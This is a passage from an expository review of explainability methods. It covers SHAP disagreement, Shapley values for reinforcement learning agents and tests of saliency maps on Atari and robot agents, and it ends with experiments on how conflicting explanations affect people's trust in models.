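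The choice of explanation method can completely hide the difference between two models. If every applicant's income matches her neighbourhood's, the two income models give every real applicant the same score. Conditional SHAP then gives each income 1 point under both models, while marginal SHAP can reveal the difference because it also tries cases where the two incomes differ. The difference counts as a contradiction if someone cares about such cases, as an applicant who is thinking of moving house does. Apicella and colleagues rightly treat different attributions as evidence that models associate a prediction with different features, but not as proof that the models have different internal mechanisms.

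A milder reply is that different models offer complementary views of the same data. Thackshanaramana rejects this because the disagreement is concentrated in certain decisions. When the explanations of four models had an average rank correlation above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with them 89.2% of the time, but when the correlation was below 0.5, it agreed 34.1% of the time. This pattern helps in deciding which explanations to trust, but it does not refute the reply. For example, the multiplying and adding models rank the two features differently only for applicants who have one and lack the other, and that difference follows from how the two models work.

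The defence of SHAP is weakest when people use explanations to learn about the world. Breiman showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree that predicted delays in criminal cases. One branch singled out District N, where delays were longer, and he overheard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge understood the tree and may have been right about District N. But Breiman had also found that removing 2% or 3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error, so another good tree might not have singled out District N. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) concludes more generally that researchers cannot determine which of many equally good models generated the data.

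The refused applicant wants to know about the bank's model, but she may need months to act on the explanation, and the bank may have retrained the model by then. Ganesh and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations from one good model often fail on another. She could repay the amount the bank named and still be refused. The bank could test its advice on several retrained models before giving it, and tell her if it does not work on them.

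## Why one agent's explanations change from state to state

The bank's model scores an applicant once, so there is one decision to explain. A reinforcement learning agent makes many related decisions, and anyone who watches it sees the explanations for those decisions one after another. The explanations can seem to conflict even when the policy, the explanation method and its settings stay the same.

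At each step, the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. The action also helps to determine the next state. The policy gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training adjusts it to make the expected return as large as possible. The return from step $t$ is the sum of all later rewards $R$,

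$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less.

Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that a feature attribution may show which features influenced one action, but not how that action serves the agent's long-term aim. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Explanations of single actions are the most likely to seem contradictory, because readers naturally take each one to describe how the agent decides in general.

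### A taxi with one rule

Suppose a self-driving taxi observes whether its fuel is low and whether its next passenger is to the left or the right. The only filling station is on the left. The taxi goes right if its fuel is fine and the passenger is on the right, and otherwise it goes left. Let the output be 1 for right and 0 for left, and suppose the four possible states are equally common. The Shapley values are then:

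| Fuel | Passenger | Output | Contribution of fuel | Contribution of passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Right | 0 (left) | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| Fine | Left | 0 (left) | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| Low | Left | 0 (left) | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| Fine | Right | 1 (right) | 3/8 | 3/8 |

To derive the first row, start with the expected output when neither feature is known. It is 1/4, because the taxi goes right in one state out of four. If only the fuel is known to be low, the expected output is 0. If only the passenger is known to be on the right, it is 1/2, because the fuel is fine in half of those states. With both known, it is 0. Averaging over the two orders gives:

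$$\phi_{\text{fuel}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0 - \tfrac{1}{4}) + (0 - \tfrac{1}{2})\big] = -\tfrac{3}{8}, \qquad \phi_{\text{side}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}) + (0 - 0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

Together they make −1/4, the gap between the output of 0 and the average of 1/4.

Suppose the taxi drives left to refuel and later drives left again to fetch a passenger. In the first explanation, the main reason is the fuel, and the passenger's side counts slightly against going left. In the second, the main reason is the passenger's side, and the fuel counts slightly against going left. The taxi followed the same rule each time and both explanations are correct, but someone who read both might conclude that its priorities had changed.

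Such reversals are unavoidable with this kind of explanation. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, prove that a feature's contributions to the probability of an action average to zero over the states the agent visits. This is because the Shapley values measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, which cancel out. Both columns of contributions in the table, for example, add up to zero. So if a feature counts towards an action in one state, it must count against that action in another.

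So averaging the signed contributions over a journey reveals nothing about the policy. Averaging their sizes gives 1/4 for each of the taxi's features, which is a fair summary of their importance but omits whether each contribution was positive or negative. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) instead fits a readable policy to the agent's behaviour, so that a single rule accounts for every state.

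### Harmless variation and real inconsistency

Different explanations of the same action can both be true. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, imagine a classifier that labels one photograph a savannah because it contains a zebra and another because it contains a baobab tree. The two explanations are compatible. There would be a problem only if the classifier gave some other photograph of a zebra a different label. Dasgupta and colleagues call the property at stake sufficiency. For a model $f$, an input $x$ with explanation $e(x)$, and inputs $x'$ drawn from those that arise in practice,

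$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \;\big|\; e(x) \text{ also holds for } x'\big).$$

The taxi's two main reasons for going left, low fuel and a passenger on the left, both have a sufficiency of 1 because the taxi goes left whenever either is true, so the variation between them is harmless. If the reason given for going left were instead "the passenger is on the right", its sufficiency would be 1/2, because that is true in two states and the taxi goes left in only one of them.

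People notice when an explanation that holds for one case fails for another. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) warns that a customer refused a loan may object that someone else met the conditions given for the refusal and still got one. It proposes explanations that hold for every past case they cover. One of its rules, which combines a poor external risk score with heavy use of existing credit, covers 700 people, all of whom the model rated high-risk.

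Sufficiency also depends on which states are common. "The passenger is on the right" has a sufficiency of 0.5 as a reason for going right if the taxi's fuel is low half the time, but 0.9 if it is low only 10% of the time. An explanation that was adequate in testing may therefore mislead people in a city with fewer filling stations, where fuel is low more often.

Dasgupta and colleagues also define consistency, which requires inputs with the same explanation to have the same output. They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its attributions add up to the output minus a constant, and that LIME is not. But shortening a SHAP explanation can easily break this guarantee. Suppose the taxi's screen lists the features by importance but leaves out whether each attribution is positive or negative. It would show "fuel and passenger's side, equally" both when the fuel is low with the passenger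 on the left and when the fuel is fine with the passenger on the right, even though the taxi goes left in the first case and right in the second.

Some real inconsistencies pass both tests. Suppose the taxi also observes the colour of the passenger's coat, which its rule ignores and which is unrelated to anything else. When the fuel is low and the passenger is on the left, either fact is enough to make the taxi go left. If the explanation ranks fuel first for a passenger in a red coat and the passenger's side first for one in a blue coat, the two rankings cannot both be right. The states are alike in everything the policy uses, so the difference must come from the explanation method, perhaps from random sampling. With a black-box policy, nobody knows in advance which features it ignores, so researchers have to test the policy as well as read its explanations to find such cases.

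### Explaining an action, an outcome or a prediction

Explanations of a single step can also differ because they explain different things about it. To separate these explanations, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) introduced SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, and extended it in 2025. SVERL computes how much each feature contributes to one of three quantities: the probability of the agent's action, the agent's expected return, or someone's prediction of that return. Each quantity needs its own payoff $v(S)$ for a set $S$ of known features.

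For an action $a$ in state $s$, the payoff is the average probability of $a$ over the states that match $s$ on the known features. With $\tilde{s}$ for a state drawn from those the agent visits,

$$v_{\text{action}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \;\big|\; \tilde{s}_S = s_S\big].$$

The formula for a prediction is the same, except that the predicted return $\hat{V}(\tilde{s})$ replaces $\pi(a \mid \tilde{s})$. The payoff for an outcome is the expected return if the agent must act on only the known features whenever it is in state $s$, but sees all features in every other state.

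The 2025 paper illustrates the difference with a car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles, although turning left would lead to the destination by an equally long route. The second sign points left and gives 2 miles, and a wrong turn there takes the car off the map and ends the trip. Every move costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the expected return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Direction and distance get equal contributions in this example, so the table has one number for both:

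| Quantity explained | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the sign, the car would take its usual turn at either junction with a probability of 0.5. Either feature alone identifies the junction and raises the probability to 1, so the two share the increase of 0.5. The expected return at the first junction does not depend on the sign, because both turns are equally good. At the second, a random turn would lower the expected return from 9 to 4, so the features share 5 points. Without the sign, the predicted return would be 8.5, the average of the two returns. The first sign lowers it to 8 and the second raises it to 9.

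At the first junction, the sign contributes positively to the action, nothing to the outcome and negatively to the prediction. These numbers would seem contradictory to an engineer who saw them in three reports, each headed "importance of the road sign".

Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work often confused these tasks. Several studies applied SHAP to an agent's value function, its estimate of the expected return in each state. This explains a prediction, and treating it as an explanation of the agent's performance can overstate or understate a feature's effect. In a small grid from the 2023 paper, the best move is north from every square. The expected return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. In a lower square, SHAP assigns the agent's row a value of −0.5, because knowing the row lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8. Yet the agent would go north even without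 knowing its row, so knowing it has no effect on the agent's return.

The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function is 0 in every state. Explaining that function gives every square an attribution of 0, including the two whose marks force the agent to block. SVERL's explanation of the outcome gives those two squares the highest attributions.

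Explanations can change between states even within one of the three tasks. In another grid, the best move is east from the first square of the bottom row and north from every other square on the agent's route. Information that it is in the bottom row makes the agent more likely to go east. This raises its expected return by 2 points in the first square but lowers it by 1/6 of a point in the next square, where a wall blocks the way east. The effect differs even though the row feature has the same value in both squares, and this variation is also harmless.

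Expected return also doesn't show when the rewards arrive. Two actions may have the same expected return even though one leads to a reward immediately and the other only after many steps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) addresses this by splitting the expected outcome into one part for each future time step.

Even correct values for the right task can be misread. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that in one state of a standard taxi simulation, the taxi's vertical position contributed more to its performance than its horizontal position. They explained that an agent that knew only its horizontal position might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place and incur a penalty. In 2025, they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two contributions. They maintain that their explanation was not entirely wrong but considered only some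 of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over. The original explanation made sense, so nothing in it would have alerted a reader to the mistake.

### Choosing the states for comparison

An agent's Shapley values depend on how common each state is, just as a loan applicant's depend on the baseline. Suppose the taxi's fuel is fine and the passenger is on the right, and that the passenger is equally likely to be on either side. If the fuel is low half the time, fuel and the passenger's side get 0.375 each. If it is low 10% of the time, fuel gets 0.075 and the passenger's side gets 0.475. If it is low 90% of the time, fuel gets 0.675 and the passenger's side gets 0.275. The rarer condition gets more credit because learning that it holds changes the expected output more.

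SVERL uses the steady-state distribution, which is how often the agent is in each state when it follows its policy. This bases the explanation on situations the agent actually meets, but it also makes the explanation of one action depend on everything else that happens to the agent. If the operator fitted a larger tank, so that the taxi seldom ran low, the passenger's side would go from being tied as the main reason for going right to being the main reason alone, even though the taxi's rule would be the same.

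The choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values arises here too. Suppose the car reads only the direction on each sign. The conditional version, which SVERL uses by default, still gives direction and distance 0.25 each, because either one reveals which junction the car has reached. The marginal version gives direction 0.5 and distance 0. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because the marginal one can create impossible states, such as a sign that points left and gives 10 miles. They add that neural networks tend to use every available feature to some degree, so guaranteeing zero for unused features is less useful than it seems. But an engineer who wants to know whether the car would handle wrong distances on its signs needs the marginal version or a direct test.

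Exact SVERL values also take a lot of computation, because a single explanation can require a sum over every set of features and every state. For a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, that sum has more than 11 billion terms. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values instead. Their estimates were less accurate when the training states came from earlier versions of the agent, and reweighting those states only partly corrected the error. If the agent was still learning, its explanations could also lag behind sudden changes in its policy. Updating the explanation networks ten times for every policy update kept the error fairly low. A lagging explanation is a real inconsistency, because it describes a policy the agent no longer follows.

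### Mapping where the action stays the same

The search method in *STACHE*, which Andrew Elashkin and Orna Grumberg released in December 2025, maps the region where an action stays the same and finds the smallest changes that alter it. It avoids the choice of a state distribution by querying the policy on individual states. The distance between two states is

$$d(s, s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |s_j - s'_j| \; + \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}[s_j \ne s'_j],$$

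so moving one square or changing the passenger's destination each counts as one step. The search starts at the current state and checks all states one step away. It continues outwards from each state with the same action and stops at each state with a different one.

One can run this search by hand on the taxi rule, starting from the state with low fuel and the passenger on the right. Restoring the fuel makes the taxi go right, so that is the smallest change that alters the action. If the passenger moves to the left instead, the taxi still goes left, so the search continues from there and reaches the state with fine fuel and the passenger on the left. All three states where the taxi goes left therefore belong to one region, and the main reason reverses inside it. Such a reversal is worth investigating but does not prove that an explanation is wrong. Here the smallest changes help settle the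 question. Restoring the fuel in the first state and moving the passenger in the last match the main reasons that SHAP gave, and these changes do not depend on how often the fuel is low.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid. Each of the 500 states is defined by the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. When a trained agent picked up a passenger, the region contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. When it drove south towards a passenger, the region contained 125 of the 500 states. A half-trained agent drove the wrong way from the same starting state, and its region contained only that state.

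The size of a region is therefore informative only together with the action. A pickup should depend on exactly where the taxi and passenger are, while driving south should be right in many situations. An untrained agent that tried to drive into a wall had a region of nine states, larger than the trained agent's region for a correct pickup.

The exact search becomes impractical when regions are large, because it must query every state in the region and along its edge. Ten features of ten values each give 10 billion states, so a region covering a quarter of them would take at least 2.5 billion queries. A shorter version stops once it has found all the nearest changes. If those are a single step away, this version needs only about 20 queries in the same example. But it maps only part of the region, so it may not show whether two distant states are in the same region.

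Both versions require discrete states and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The regions can also include states that the agent would never reach, where its training may not have prepared it to act sensibly. The results also depend on how the user describes a state. When the taxi is about to go right, changing the fuel to low and moving the passenger to the left each take one step. If the user instead records fuel in litres, with 30 in the tank and anything below 5 counting as low, the fuel change takes 26 steps, and moving the passenger is the only smallest change left.

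## Tests of explanations on game-playing and simulated agents

The taxi in the last section followed a known rule, so its explanations were easy to check. A trained network comes with no such rule, but in a game or simulation, researchers can change one thing, such as an object's position, and see whether the agent then behaves as the explanation led them to expect.

### Moving objects in Breakout and Amidar

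Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that hardly anyone had run such tests on agents. They searched 90 papers on saliency maps for agents and found 46 claims about how Atari agents behave, in 11 of the papers. All 46 relied on reading a bright region of the map as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence. For one of these, researchers added a pellet to Ms. Pac-Man to see whether an agent had memorised its route. Other claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

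Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own, with one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar. They made three kinds of map. One uses gradients, one blurs a small region of the screen and measures how much the policy changes, and one hides a whole object behind the background colour. All three alter pixels, so they can create pictures that the game would never show. To test the maps, the researchers instead altered the game using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets them set the position of every object and then draws the screen as usual.

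In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and their saliency maps highlight the area around it. Many people take this to mean that agents learn to aim at tunnels, in which case the maps should also highlight a tunnel somewhere else. Atrey and colleagues found that the tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left and, separately, mirroring the whole scene. The highlighted region did not follow the tunnel in either case.

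This is evidence against the agent having a general skill of aiming at tunnels, but it does not show that the maps were unfaithful. If the network had learned to respond to a gap in one place, a faithful map should change when the gap moves. The experiment compared only the maps, but checking whether the agent still sent the ball to the moved tunnel could have distinguished between these possibilities.

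Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. All four changes worsened the agent's play to some degree, mostly because it died earlier, but the score stayed about as salient as before. With the object-hiding maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. Changes in the map therefore accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much the agent's play suffered. (The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations statistically insignificant, while its table has only one that is. They are weak either way.)

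The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing it lowered the agent's performance, but not how the agent used the score or that some changes would lower performance more than others.

The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between saliency and distance over 1,000 frames of play. This overstates the result for the blurring maps, where all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were nearer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, and only one of the five was statistically significant. Distance probably did not make the enemies salient, though someone who had only watched the game could easily have concluded that it did.

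Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Their own experiments support this advice but can't show how often the maps mislead, because they cover only two games, one type of agent and three hypotheses chosen after watching the agents play.

### A hidden opponent in Pong

Some of the 46 claims came from a 2017 study of Pong by Sam Greydanus and colleagues. The agent seemed to attend to little except its own paddle just before its winning shot, and only to the ball just after. They suspected that the agent had adapted too closely to its particular opponent, but did not test this.

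Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found strong evidence for a version of that suspicion. Their neural network agent won its games by an average of 16.4 points, and its saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. They then made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how the opponent played. The agent could still see the ball and its own paddle, but it could no longer return the ball and did about as badly as an agent that moves at random.

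The opponent in Pong is a program that moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. Delfosse and colleagues sampled positions from 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996 between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle will therefore nearly always be in line with the ball. The paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen. As with the applicant's income and her neighbourhood's income in the loan example, the two heights are so closely related that an observer can't tell from ordinary play which one the agent uses.

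The discovery came from a different kind of agent, which the researchers call a SCoBot. It chooses its actions in steps that a person can inspect:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen with named properties, such as position and size.
2. Fixed formulas turn these into named relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these concepts alone, and a decision tree then learns to imitate the network and replaces it.

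Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's decision in one Pong position and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This led them to examine how the opponent moves and to build the version with the invisible paddle, where the SCoBot also failed.

The tree explains only the SCoBot, so the evidence that the ordinary network uses the same shortcut is that it fails the same test. Making the paddle invisible is a slightly ambiguous test, because the unfamiliar picture might confuse a network for other reasons. In a second version, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, so its height no longer reveals the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance,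 which makes the shortcut the most likely explanation.

The saliency map was arguably correct, since the opponent's paddle did matter to the agent. But people who saw three highlighted objects assumed the agent used each of them as a human player would. A saliency map shows only where the important pixels are, so it can't correct that assumption.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBot by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and its average lead in the normal game was 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before. They also trained agents with an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and these agents did not rely on the opponent either.

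This kind of repair requires a list of concepts, so that the wrong one can be deleted. The researchers extracted a nearly perfect list from the game's memory. When they simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, versions of the agent that kept the neural network learned about as well as before in every game but one. A list of objects is also not enough for a game like Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent needs to know the layout of the maze.

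Blüml and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in other Atari games by making changes that should not make a game harder, such as stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. They compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games. People did better after the change in 13 games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10. The decision-tree SCoBots lost less than 30% in nine games, so named concepts helped but did not remove the problem. The paper's title goes well beyond this evidence, which comes from small agents that each learned a single game.

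### Eighty-two taxis with the same behaviour

In Pong, changing the game showed which of two correlated features an agent used. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) asked whether agents that behave identically can still differ internally, as equally accurate classifiers do. They used a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy with a program called Storm, recorded the policy's action in every state, and trained 100 neural networks to imitate those actions, using the same data but different random seeds.

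Test drives can't establish that two of these networks behave identically, because passengers appear at random locations. If two policies differ only in a situation that arises in one drive out of 1,000, then 100 drives will miss the difference about 90% of the time. Gross and colleagues instead worked out everything that each policy could ever do. Their software starts from the initial state, asks the policy for its action and adds every state that could follow, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left. If $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\pi(s)$ is the action the policy chooses in $s$, the result is a Markov chain with the probabilities

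$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = P\big(s' \mid s, \pi(s)\big).$$

Two policies with the same chain visit the same states with the same probabilities. Of the 100 policies, 82 had the same chain and always completed all five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine groups, and the policies in every group could fail.

The 82 policies often ranked the ten state features differently. The paper lists the rankings of 21 policies that each share a ranking with at least one other policy, and there are nine different rankings among them. Each of the remaining 61 policies apparently had a unique ranking.

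The listed differences are modest. All 21 policies have the same top five features, so feature agreement for the top five is 1 for every pair, and even the two least similar rankings have a rank correlation of 0.85. The top feature is always a flag for whether the run is over, which presumably never changes while the taxi is driving. It can still rank first because the ranking is based on gradients, which can be large even for a constant feature.

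Gross and colleagues also combined the gradients over all states in the training data, so their result applies to each policy as a whole. Like the global rankings of retrained credit models, it does not show that two taxis would have different explanations for the same turn.

To see whether the internal differences matter, the researchers took five of the identical policies and gave them more jobs. The table shows each policy's probability of completing them all:

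| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

At seven jobs, one policy always succeeded and two always failed. No test on the original task could have revealed this difference, because all five policies behaved identically on it. A majority vote among them always completed seven jobs but never eight.

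The feature rankings would not have predicted the failures either. The longer task probably caused them because the counter of completed jobs rose above any value in the training data, yet the listed policies rank that counter only sixth to eighth out of ten. Gross and colleagues also report no comparison with policies that share a ranking, which might have diverged just as much. The experiment shows that policies can behave identically on one task and differently on another, but it does not link the failures to the differences in explanation.

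### Predictions about recorded traffic

In a related study, *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's action, such as steering left at low speed, from the positions and movements of the objects around it. No agent was driving; they used 2,131 real driving scenes in which people had labelled the objects that mattered to the driver. All 100 boosted-tree models performed within 5% of the best one, as did 32 of the 116 graph neural networks, which process a whole scene as a network of related objects. For each scene, they used SHAP to rank about 40 features of the object that each model had identified as the cause of the action.

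They measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all models give the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the neural networks. For $m$ models, $W$ corresponds to an average rank correlation between pairs of

$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1},$$

which gives 0.31 for the trees and only 0.04 for the neural networks.

Some of this disagreement arises because the models may have picked different objects, so their explanations describe different things. Comparing only the models that picked a correct object is fairer, and raises $W$ to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the neural networks. The increase for the networks may not reflect greater agreement, because $m$ random rankings have an average $W$ of $1/m$, so seven unrelated networks would also score 0.14 on average. A single network always scores 1, which may be why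 the highest value among correct networks was exactly 1. Spieker and colleagues interpret that value as perfect agreement.

The trees seemed to agree better about which features rank highest, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9. Kappa is meant to be 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but this version appears to be calculated as if a model choosing at random would mark half of all features as important. If every model marks only five of 42, even random choices would score about 0.58, because the models would agree on most of the features they leave out. For the top ten, random choices would score about 0.27, so a kappa of 0.6 would be evidence of agreement.

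### Larger agents

Small games can show that an explanation can mislead, but not how often this happens in other environments. The Pong agent shows that a map can look reasonable even when the agent relies on a shortcut. Few real environments, however, contain anything as predictable as the Pong opponent. Gross and colleagues could compare policies exactly only because their environment has a finite list of states, about 72,000 in the full model, and nobody could write such a list for a robot with a camera. Larger agents also learn from more varied data, which may remove some shortcuts and introduce others.

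Several studies from 2026 tested robot policies built on large models that take in camera images and written instructions. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blurred random parts of the image and measured how much the robot's next action changed. They then calculated what share of the most influential parts lay on irrelevant background, such as walls or reflections. Policies with a larger share there tended to do worse in unfamiliar conditions. This result is more encouraging than the Pong case because it shows that a map of influential parts can give warning of failures. However, the method would not have caught the Pong shortcut, because the opponent's paddle is a legitimate part of the game, so nobody would have labelled it as background.

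*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) applied the same blurring method and Integrated Gradients to four agents that follow directions through buildings. The researchers marked the parts of the image that should matter at 200 decision points. Of the most influential 1% of pixels, between 48% and 66% lay in the marked areas according to the blurring method, and between 42% and 52% according to Integrated Gradients. For the most influential half of pixels, the methods differed by at most three percentage points. These figures measure how plausible each method's map is, so they can't show which method is more faithful.

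Makowski and colleagues also found that an agent's sensitivity at one step is a poor guide to how it will do over a whole route. Two of the agents, AwareVLN and NaVILA, choose their images of earlier steps in the same way. Blurring these images changed AwareVLN's next action less than NaVILA's. Yet when 90% of these images were blurred throughout a route, AwareVLN's success rate fell from 58% to 16%, while NaVILA's fell from 50% to 14%. An agent may recover from a changed action by using its other inputs, or a small change may lead it into a situation it can't recover from.

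Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, reran the whole task each time they removed an input. They divided a robot arm's successful run into phases and calculated a Shapley value for each input in each phase, with task completion as the payoff, much as SVERL uses an agent's return. In 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to another. An explanation that named one main input for the whole task would have hidden this change. The Shapley values were also more faithful than one-step sensitivity in identifying the information the task required.

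The method needs a simulator that can restart from the same state many times. Kim and Park averaged over 128 random orders of the inputs, so a task with three phases and four inputs would take more than 1,600 runs to explain. Some runs succeeded even though the arm never returned to its original path. In those cases, judging an input by how far its removal moved the arm would have exaggerated the input's importance.

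## What explanations do to people's trust

A doctor who reads LIME's reasons for a flu diagnosis has to decide whether to accept the diagnosis, and an engineer who looks at a robot's saliency map has to decide whether to let the robot run. Tests of faithfulness and agreement cannot show what these people will decide. Researchers study these decisions in experiments, but they use the word "trust" for several different measurements.

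Stated trust is how much people say they trust a model, usually on a scale of five or seven points. Reliance is how often they follow its advice. Calibrated reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers are right. If a person accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and replaces a share $r$ of the wrong ones with the correct answer, then

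$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1 - p)\,r.$$

Suppose a loan officer checks 100 decisions by a model that gets 80 of them right. She accepts 90% of the right decisions and overrules half of the wrong ones, so 72 + 10 = 82 of her final decisions are correct. If persuasive explanations make her trust the model more, and she now accepts 95% of the right decisions and 95% of the wrong ones, the total drops to 76 + 1 = 77.

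Blind trust can still improve the decisions of someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. If 80 of 100 recommendations are good, an officer who accepts 60% of both the good and the bad gets 56 decisions right, 48 by accepting good advice and 8 by rejecting bad advice. Accepting everything would get 80 right. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) uses this point to explain why explanations improved people's decisions in an earlier study by Lai and Tan. The AI in that study was much more accurate than the participants, so trusting it more helped them even if they could not spot its errors. In the 2020 paper's own experiment, explanations of single predictions improved neither calibration nor accuracy.

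### Two models that disagree about a review

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, ran the most direct test of what conflicting explanations do to reliance. They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or written by paid writers who had never stayed there. Everyone saw the same model's predictions, 12 of them right and 8 wrong, and each of four groups of about 45 people saw something different with them:

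- nothing more than the prediction;
- the words that LIME picked out as supporting the prediction;
- those words, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and the words supporting it;
- the first model's words both for and against its own prediction.

People who saw the second model's disagreement followed the first model's wrong predictions less often than people who saw only the supporting words (p < 0.001) or people who saw words for and against from one model (p = 0.009). The effect therefore did not come just from seeing evidence on both sides. The group that saw the disagreement also reported the lowest trust of the four groups. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

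Reingold and colleagues suggest that dissent may help to calibrate trust, but their figures fit a simpler account, in which dissent led people to ignore the AI. Agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was 0.34 among people who saw one explanation and 0.115 in an extra group of 45 who had no AI help. Among people who saw a dissenting explanation, agreement was about as low as with no AI help. If people reject more wrong predictions but their accuracy stays the same, they must also reject more right ones, by the same number. One participant reported consulting the AI briefly before deciding to "go with my own determination".

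Dissent had little chance to do more in this experiment because the two models disagreed about all 20 reviews, so a disagreement gave no clue about which predictions were wrong. Participants also lost no accuracy by ignoring the AI, because people without help got 61% of these reviews right and the model got 60%. Over the whole dataset, the model is right 87% of the time and people at most 62%, so people who always relied on their own judgement would get about 25 fewer answers right in every 100.

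The two models disagreed about only 10% of reviews, so disagreement without retraining would be rare and might indicate harder cases. Reingold and colleagues also propose retraining a model until it disagrees about whichever case the user is considering. This seems a mistake if the aim is calibrated reliance, because a warning that can be produced for nearly every case gives users little information about any particular one.

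The experiment also doesn't show how much the explanations mattered, because no group saw the second model's opposite prediction without its supporting words. Learning that another model disagrees might be enough to make people cautious. A conflict between two models' predictions also differs from one between LIME and SHAP explanations of the same prediction.

### Arguments for and against one answer

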